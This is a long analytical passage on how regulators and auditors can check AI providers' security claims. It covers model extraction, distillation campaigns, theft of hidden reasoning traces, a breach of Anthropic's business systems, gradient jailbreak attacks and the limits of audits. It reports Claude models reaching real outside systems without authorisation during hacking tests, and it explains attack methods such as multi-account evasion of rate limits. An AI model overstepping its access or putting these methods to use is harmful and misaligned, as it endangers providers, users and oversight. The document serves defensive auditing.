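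Giving less precise answers makes extraction somewhat harder. If the bank rounds to whole percentages, the two answers above show only that the first weight lies between about 0.40 and 0.49, and the attacker needs more queries to narrow the range. When a service returned only a label such as "approve", Tramèr and colleagues could still match several kinds of model on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. The attacker also has to know or guess the type of model, as the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) points out.

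If the CV assistant's provider has the model fill in fixed fields and ordinary code calculate the score, this would protect the score from hidden instructions but make the scoring rule easier to copy. If the code adds up weighted fields, a competitor could probably recover the weights with a few dozen invented CVs.

### A language model's last layer

Methods that recover small networks exactly don't scale to large language models, which have billions of parameters. In 2024, however, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer of several commercial models (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*).

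A language model's last step is to multiply a list of internal numbers by a matrix to get a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The length of that list is the hidden dimension. One version of Meta's LLaMA has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each set of 32,000 scores is a mixture of only 4,096 patterns. An attacker can collect the scores for many random prompts and count how many sets are linearly independent. The count rises with each new prompt until it reaches the hidden dimension, then stops. For Pythia-1.4B, a public model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the method gave 2,047. The attacker can also recover the matrix from the same scores, except for a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect the output.

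Commercial APIs returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full list of scores by using the two features together. They recovered the final matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found the hidden dimension for under $200 and estimated that recovering the matrix would cost under $2,000.

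OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Nobody had come close to copying a whole model, since the final matrix of that LLaMA version holds less than 2% of its 7 billion parameters. For an auditor, it matters more that the leak came from two features developers used every day. The CV assistant offers neither feature, and its provider can easily demonstrate this.

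### Campaigns to copy commercial models

Distillation doesn't require any parameters, and AI companies use it legitimately on their own models to make cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across the three. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

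Later figures were much larger. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese labs and attributed 151 million exchanges to one campaign by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on the practice, naming six companies that had taken billions of tokens from American models since late 2024 and spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection.

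These numbers measure how heavily the copiers queried the original models, which is only loosely related to how good their copies were. Anthropic's February account doesn't measure how much ability the copies gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits vary greatly between skills and that most distillation is fairly benign processing of existing data.

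The attribution is also hard for outsiders to check because the logs are Anthropic's own. Anthropic relied on network addresses, account details and timing, and says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, which sounds like strong evidence. The agencies' advisory contains at least one mistake. In it, the agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. Perhaps only the dates are wrong, but a regulator should ask for the underlying records before relying on a list like this.

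### Hidden reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These reasoning traces are especially useful for training a copy, so the large providers hide them or show only a summary.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) showed that attackers could recover model reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had tried to hide. The companies sent the reasoning to customers in encrypted form, but the encryption didn't tie it to one customer, conversation or model, so the researchers could get a weaker model to reveal what a stronger model from the same company had written. They couldn't compare the recovered text with the originals, but it was about as long as the reasoning the companies had billed for. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar check on two models,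 in which the lengths agreed to within 1% for more than 99% of traces.

The leak also affected customers. Panfilov and colleagues decoded reasoning from 6,708 sessions that people had posted online and found 62 API keys and 33 passwords from real users. The attack stopped working after the researchers told the companies about it.

Another researcher, Green, had already reported in May that customers could reuse the encrypted blocks elsewhere, and by Green's account the companies saw no security implications. The attack didn't require asking the stronger model to reveal anything, so close monitoring of that model could have missed it. An extraction test should therefore include every model that can read the same hidden material.

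Criminals or competitors may have found a similar weakness independently. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign, first seen in early July, that got models to reproduce protected reasoning without breaking the encryption or entering a database.

OpenAI has since reported that, in its internal tests, the success rate for extracting reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). But if each attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, 5 million attempts would still yield about 10,000 traces, and Anthropic counted 13 million exchanges from MiniMax alone. The lower rate makes a copying campaign far more expensive and easier to notice, which is probably the realistic goal.

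Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate that new methods cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99%. The company can count only the harvesting it detects, so some of the measured drop could come from copiers getting better at hiding.

O'Shei objects to keeping reasoning traces secret because customers use them to notice when an agent is going wrong. Secrecy also hinders regulators, since the text that would help a competitor copy a model would also help an investigator work out why the model rejected an applicant.

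### What the CV assistant's provider could show

The most useful evidence would be a graph showing how closely copies match the original model as the number of queries increases. For the CV-screening assistant, a tester would train copies on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 CVs that the assistant has scored, then compare each copy's scores with the assistant's on new CVs. The graph should start at zero queries, because a model trained without any of the assistant's scores will still agree with it about many applicants.

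The tester also has to decide what makes a good copy. Carlini and colleagues distinguish accuracy, where the copy does the job as well as the original, from fidelity, where it gives the same answer as the original to every input. A competitor mainly wants accuracy, but someone who wants to practise attacks wants fidelity, even on strange CVs that no competitor would care about.

Suppose the copy's score is within 5 points of the assistant's on 60% of CVs with no queries, and on 90% after 50,000. One tester needed 50,000 queries to reach 90%, but a better copier might need far fewer. Panfilov and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on GPT-5.4 mini's answers to 10,000 prompts. The small model scored 68.4% on a maths test, but 76.0% when the researchers used the same prompts and also reconstructed approximate reasoning from the visible summaries. Defences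 that spoil the answers for copiers can also look better than they are. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found that they can fail once the copier trains the copy further by rewarding correct answers.

An inspector can check what the interface reveals by listing every field and option in the API, including how many decimal places it returns. This might catch a leak like the one Carlini and colleagues found, if the inspector considers how features work together. It can't rule out distillation, because the API has to return the score that customers pay for.

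Rate limits are just as easy to check but much easier to get around. With a limit of 500 CVs a day, one account would need 100 days to make 50,000 queries, but 100 accounts would need one day. A thousand accounts could submit 50 CVs each over several months and look like small employers. One large employer could collect 50,000 scores just by saving its ordinary results for a year.

An auditor can use planted attempts to test a provider's claim that it detects extraction. The auditor opens accounts without telling the monitoring staff, runs several copying campaigns, and records how many scores each one collects before anyone intervenes. An alarm after 60,000 queries comes too late if a good copy takes 50,000. Some campaigns should be fast and repetitive, and others slow, spread over many accounts and mixed with real CVs. The agencies' advisory suggests watching for new accounts that immediately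 use their full allowance, which would miss a copier who starts slowly.

Even if the monitoring staff catch all of 20 similar campaigns, the 95% upper bound on the share they would miss is about 14%, and that bound applies only to campaigns of that kind. Someone actually trying to copy the model can go more slowly or use more accounts than the auditor did. Checking that each customer is a real employer would probably help more, and a firm with a few hundred business customers can do this more thoroughly than Anthropic.

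The monitoring also has to avoid disrupting honest customers. Anthropic's filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), but customers may still have to pay for blocked requests. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. This would be a bad idea for a hiring system, because real applicants would get false scores if the suspicion were wrong.

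Fingerprints could identify a copy after someone has made it. The provider keeps a secret set of odd CVs on which its assistant gives unusual scores, and later submits them to a competitor's product. If an independently built model had a 10% chance of matching each score, and the matches were independent of one another, its chance of matching at least 15 out of 20 would be less than one in 100 billion. But two products fine-tuned from the same base model may share many oddities without any copying, so the provider should try the same CVs on other products built on that base model.

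Published evidence of this kind is still tentative. When Panfilov and colleagues started Moonshot's Kimi-K3 off with a few words of Claude Opus 4.8's hidden reasoning, its style became more like Claude's, and some answers were almost identical to Claude's. This fits the agencies' statement that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on Claude's output, although the agencies list other Claude models, not Opus 4.8. Kimi-K3 could also have picked up the style from Claude text that other people had posted online. The researchers call their analysis exploratory.

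Failing to find a fingerprint proves even less, because the copier may have removed it with further training or may use the copy privately, where the provider cannot test it.

### The break-in at Anthropic

None of this evidence applies to theft of the weight files. To assess protection against theft, a regulator would look at access controls, logs and attempted break-ins. A real break-in at Anthropic shows that much can remain unclear afterwards.

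In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents entered through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed limited access. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) lists meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages among the exposed material.

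The break-in showed that there was a way into those business systems that month, but not whether there was also a way to the weights. Anthropic said that nobody had accessed its weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. That could mean the company separates its weights well from its business systems, or that Cathedral's agents never seriously tried to reach the weights.

It is also unclear how much of the activity Anthropic's monitoring missed. The company said it had detected some of it before Cathedral reported it and had closed the access the same day. Neither company is a neutral source. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, notes Cathedral's links to Musk, whose business interests include a rival AI developer. This is a reason for caution about anything that only Cathedral reports, but not about the access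 that Anthropic confirmed.

A regulator would learn more from a planned break-in explicitly aimed at the weights, and a record of everyone who can read the files. The CV assistant's provider shouldn't count on noticing a large transfer, because if the model has 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the files take up only 16 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

### Practising on a copy

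Model extraction is a commercial problem for the provider, but it also matters to regulators because a copy makes other attacks easier. Tramèr and colleagues warned in 2016 that someone who extracts a spam or fraud filter can use the copy to learn how to evade the original.

The person most likely to extract a copy of the CV assistant's model is probably someone who sells CV-writing services, rather than an applicant. With a reasonably good copy, the seller could test 100,000 hidden instructions or flattering phrases offline, with no rate limit and no logs for the provider to check. Customers would then submit only the most effective ones. The robustness claim for prompt injection covered an attacker with 100 tries, and the provider's monitoring might record only one.

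The copy helps an attacker only if attacks that work on it also work on the original. A copy can match the assistant on ordinary CVs but respond quite differently to a hidden instruction, especially if it uses another base model. A tester can measure this by developing attacks on a copy and counting how many succeed against the assistant on the first attempt. If many do, the provider should drop the 100-try limit from its injection claim and test against attackers who have unlimited practice. If the provider's weights are already public, it should do both from the start, because anyone can practise on the original.

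## How vendor attestations, commissioned tests and audits compare

The CV assistant's provider could itself produce nearly all the evidence described so far by running the injection tests, scanning the model for backdoors and training the copies. How far an employer or regulator should trust the results depends on who did the checking and on what terms.

A vendor attestation is a provider's formal statement that its own system meets a requirement. In a commissioned test, the provider hires an outside firm to attack or examine the system within limits the provider sets, and the firm reports to the provider. In an independent audit, an outside party decides what to examine, compares the provider's claims with non-public evidence, and reaches a conclusion the provider can't change.

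People often call all three "audits", so it is safer to ask six questions about a document than to rely on its title. The table gives the answers for five common types of document. The security certificate in the table is for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

| Document | Who states the claim | Who chooses the tests | What the checker may see | Who pays | Who answers for a false statement | When it expires |
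|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU declaration of conformity | Provider | Provider | Everything | Provider | Provider, who risks a fine | No fixed date, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment |
| System card | Developer | Developer | Everything | Developer | Developer, mainly under general law on misleading statements | No fixed date |
| Commissioned red-team report | Testing firm | Provider sets the scope, firm designs the attacks | Whatever the provider allows, often only the API | Provider | Testing firm, usually only to the provider | No fixed date, but it covers only the version tested |
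| Security certificate | Certification body | Certification body, following the standard | A sample of policies, records and staff | Provider | Certification body, which can lose its accreditation | After three years, with yearly checks |
| Notified body's assessment | Notified body, alongside the provider's own declaration | Provider first, then the notified body if it wants more | Technical file and data, and the model itself only if other evidence falls short | Provider | Provider and notified body | After four years at most for Annex III systems, five for Annex I |

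The provider or developer pays in every row of the table. Under the AI Act, the provider can usually also choose which notified body assesses its system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

The documents also cover different things. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and conformity with the European quality management standard both provide evidence about how the company works, but almost none about whether its assistant resists prompt injection.

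### The case for relying on the provider

Vendor attestation takes little effort, because nobody has to teach an outsider how the system works or arrange secure access to it. The provider's engineers also know the system best, including which filters are running, which contractor cleaned the hiring archive and which customers have a special version. They can test every release instead of one a year.

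A false statement can also be costly. By signing the EU declaration of conformity, the provider takes legal responsibility for meeting the Act's requirements. National authorities can fine a provider that breaches its duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They don't have to prove that the provider lied, although they consider intent and negligence when setting the amount. Giving an authority or a notified body misleading information is a separate offence, with a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

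These fines are much less of a threat to a small company, because the maximum for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of the two amounts. If the CV assistant's provider has a turnover of €3 million, the maximum fine for breaching its duties is €90,000. If authorities catch one such breach in ten, the average fine per breach is at most €9,000, which is probably less than the cost of a decent adaptive test. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which is likely to be the stronger threat for a company with one product.

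The threat also depends on whether someone can show that the statement was false, which is practical only if the claim is specific enough to test. A regulator that relies on attestations should therefore care a great deal about how providers word them.

### A sincere provider can be wrong

Fines can't make a provider report something it doesn't know. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking abilities. One partner firm had built all the tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

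The company searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. They then found a fourth incident, from January.

If Anthropic had attested in early August that there were three incidents, the statement would have been wrong, though sincere and based on a large search. A bigger fine wouldn't have corrected the error, because Anthropic believed the count was right. Preparing for an outside review led it to correct the count before METR had received the transcripts.

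Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is much better evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because a scan that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this scan already knew what those four looked like.

Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anyone at the company who vouched for that safeguard during those months would have been mistaken in good faith. Both errors occurred at a company with a large safety staff. A small firm that sells a CV screener may well make similar mistakes and never find them.

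### What a commissioned test adds

An outside tester brings fresh ideas and has less reason than the vendor to hope the attacks fail. The commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode was a fairly good example, but it didn't cover the attack that a researcher published soon afterwards.

The provider controls the scope of such a test, and often whether anyone else sees the result. Suppose attacks on the CV assistant succeed 1% of the time, so that it just misses the pass mark of "below 1%". A firm that makes 300 independent attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing no successes. If the provider hires five such firms, the chance that at least one of them sees no successes is about 22%. The provider can then publish that firm's report, which would be accurate, and withhold the other four.

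A regulator can reduce this problem by asking for every test the provider commissioned in the past year, including any it stopped early. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which the tester records the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. This makes it harder to change the criteria afterwards, but it helps reveal unpublished tests only if someone outside the company holds the record.

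### The PIP breast implants

A notified body has more power than a commissioned tester because it can refuse a certificate, but it can still miss a product that doesn't match its paperwork. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, which needed a notified body's assessment before they could be sold in the EU. PIP chose the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, which assessed its quality system and visited its premises several times, always after giving notice. In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet the quality standards.

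Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices themselves or read the manufacturer's business records. They had to do more only if they had evidence that a device might not comply.

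This rule's weakness is that a careful fraudster leaves no such evidence in the documents a notified body normally reads. The Court left it to national law whether patients could claim compensation from the notified body, and PIP itself was insolvent. EU medical-device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits, but doesn't require any of them to be unannounced.

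The same thing could happen to the CV assistant without any fraud. Its technical file might describe a filter for invisible text that an engineer has since switched off because it kept rejecting one large customer's CVs. An inspector who read only the file would find nothing wrong. The inspector could check the settings and logs of the live service, which are the equivalent of PIP's invoices. They could also submit a CV containing white text through an ordinary customer account, which would take an afternoon.

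### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed case for audits that go beyond documents. They wrote about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable, and about companies that keep their weights private. Most of their argument also applies to high-risk systems.

One argument for outside audits is that a company under pressure to release a product has a reason to judge its own precautions sufficient, and that close teams tend to suppress doubts. An auditor who has seen several companies can also notice when one lacks a safeguard that the others have. Publishing everything would not replace an audit, because some details would help attackers and others take an expert to interpret.

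Brundage et al. also describe how an accurate finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole. For the CV assistant, an auditor might test the standard version while the largest customer uses a special one with fewer filters. The provider might change a filter a week after the audit. The model and the document reader might each pass their own tests but fail when used together. Or the API might be well protected while the weight files are stored on a poorly secured server.

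To show how much of this an audit rules out, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documentation | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Available |
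| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, past incidents, interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, all training data, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' own monitoring | Possibly early 2027, with large investments |
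| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027, with large investments |

Brundage and colleagues do not consider the top two levels feasible yet. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

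Only those top two levels are meant to deal with a company that tries to deceive its auditor. At level 1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them, and at level 2 they still assume that it isn't actively deceiving them. The audits available today therefore depend a good deal on the company's own attestations. They are useful mainly against carelessness and honest mistakes, which matters given how the fourth incident at Anthropic came to light. Neither level 1 nor level 2 would reliably have caught PIP.

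The price of audits is a problem for smaller companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Even a level 1 audit would cost the CV assistant's provider roughly a tenth of its €3 million turnover, and several times the largest fine it could receive for breaching its duties. An audit of one narrow product should cost less than an audit of a frontier developer, but the paper doesn't estimate how much less.

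The provider would also need help from the firm that made its base model. Brundage and colleagues say an audit of a company that builds on another firm's model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too.

### Objections to audits

Auditors have a reason to go easy on the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, hold no stake in the company and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also say a fee should never depend on the audit's result, but concede this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. At level 3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They want progress on other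 ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

Some recent assessors have accepted no payment, so they don't depend financially on the companies they audit, but they still need those companies' permission to return the next year.

Expertise is also scarce. Many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all would leave too few auditors. They propose barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, while letting recent former employees do narrow technical jobs under them. The risk is that the former employee does all the real work and the lead auditor merely signs. They acknowledge this and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings personally, since signatures have improved results in financial auditing.

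Companies also fear that auditors will leak trade secrets or weights. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to accountants and potential buyers, and that auditors can work on the company's premises, on monitored computers and under confidentiality agreements. They also describe trials of protected hardware that keeps the model secret from the evaluator and the test secret from the company, though these have so far used only small systems that were not in commercial use. Their answer seems adequate for most products, but the more an auditor must keep secret, the less anyone else can check the auditor's work.

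The PIP case gives the most support to the objection that audits become box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the criteria in advance but letting auditors choose their own methods and widen the scope when they find something odd. A public oversight body, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron, would inspect the audits and could strike off bad auditors. This is sensible, but they admit that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest and excessive attention to procedure despite those reforms.

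They may also be somewhat optimistic about auditing in general. Several of the paper's nearly 50 authors would gain from more demand for audits because they work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or other organisations that assess AI companies.

### Evidence that only the reviewer saw

METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reviews cover the automation of research and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Although they don't cover robustness, they are among the few published cases in which an outsider checked a developer's safety claims against private evidence. Brundage and colleagues count the earliest, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first audits at level 1.

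METR's reviewers have been willing to disagree with Anthropic. Their *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

The clearest example of what private evidence can change came in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training,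 and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A careful reader of the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was, even if every published sentence was true. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason for regulators to ask for the internal version of a document rather than the public one.

The review also shows why a verdict should come with reasons. An auditor might agree that hidden instructions rarely inflate scores in the CV assistant, but because few applicants have tried them rather than because the filters work. The verdict would be "low risk" either way, but if it rests on few applicants having tried, it could become false within a week if someone posts a working instruction online.

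Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It did neither, and the reviewers say its feedback didn't change their conclusions. But when a company can veto reviews, readers see only the ones it allows.

METR had far more access for its next assessment, which looked at how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

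METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on this access and a private version of the risk report. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, so readers can check little of the reasoning behind the main assessment. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and describe what kind of evidence was missing. This is much better than silent redaction, but most readers have to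 trust the auditor instead of the vendor.

### Assessors inside AI companies

METR's long stay was part of a new arrangement in which outside assessors work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two main reasons for it. Companies use models internally long before release, so a test of the finished model comes too late for some risks. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place the company uses it. The second reason applies equally to robustness, since nobody can tell from the CV assistant's API whether anyone reads its alarms.

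In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive information, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that it can't veto what the team publishes. That is a clear improvement on the terms of the October review. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

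OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are tighter and differ between the four.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also review selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

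Transluce can't publish results about unreleased OpenAI models. The full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the best-informed reader will be part of the organisation being assessed. In return, Transluce can tell the public what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A regulator could usefully copy that condition, because a list of refused requests shows where an audit is weak.

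Apollo Research's team of six has four months for its embedded evaluation at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a month, and Apollo can't confirm this from logs or other evidence, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

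METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. By contrast, OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says its own researchers are the main audience for the work of Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. By the six questions above, Goodfire's arrangement is closer to a commissioned test than to an audit, although Goodfire will publish some findings.

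Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these agreements don't provide that access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers say the programme falls far short of the promise. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the restrictions could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. If that happens, an honest report would state that Apollo could not tell, and readers should not take that as evidence that the models are safe.

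*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws and protects users. But a report published after the fixes should also describe the system as the assessors found it, because customers were using that version.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

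METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. But the assessors still lack the authority of bank supervisors. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors if it dislikes a report, whereas these AI companies invited their assessors and can stop inviting them.

### Government evaluators

The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft with one Republican backer, would address that objection by placing government evaluators inside AI companies (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Two other bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would also create a federal regulator and set up evaluations, but none of the three is law.

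Unlike in the voluntary arrangements, a government evaluator's access would presumably not depend on the company's goodwill, and the evaluator would have no future contract to protect. The liability rule would also give the company a reason to care about errors that evaluators miss. However, the government would have to hire from the same small pool of experts as METR and the AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough of them. European market surveillance authorities face the same difficulty with the CV assistant. Even when they can get its source code, they need people who can tell from it whether the filter for invisible text is switched on.

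## What an auditor can establish with access to the weights

An authority can learn from the source code how the CV assistant's parts fit together and whether its filters are on. It can learn much less about how the model will respond to a particular CV, because that depends on the weights. If the provider gave an auditor confidential access to the weights, the auditor could run the model as often as they liked, record its internal computations and retrain copies of it.

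Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the best-known case for this kind of access. They start from the fact that a model has far too many possible inputs to test, so an auditor who can only send queries has to guess which ones will cause trouble. They argue that the weights help in four ways:

- **Gradients.** The auditor can calculate how each part of an input affects the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail.
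- **Activations.** These are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. By changing them directly, the auditor can trigger a failure without finding the text that would cause it.
- **Fine-tuning.** The auditor can briefly retrain a copy to see whether it still has abilities that earlier training only suppressed.
- **Inspection.** The auditor can study the activations for signs of what the model knows and what it responds to.

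Casper and colleagues conclude that a white-box audit can find failures that queries miss. Later evidence supports some parts of their argument much better than others.

### Gradient attacks compared with queries

For a model that takes images as input, the gradient shows how the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. An attacker can shift every pixel a little in the most damaging direction, then repeat. Nasr and colleagues recall that programs of this kind, which needed little computation, broke defences for image classifiers far more effectively than any person could.

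Tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted slightly, so the standard method for text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to guess which token swaps might help, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. A typical run tests 512 swaps in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a string of about 20 tokens.

Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally prefer search, reinforcement learning and human attackers, all of which can work from queries alone. But their gradient attack did nearly as well as their reinforcement learning attack against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised prompt to stop jailbreaks, succeeding 96% of the time compared with 98%.

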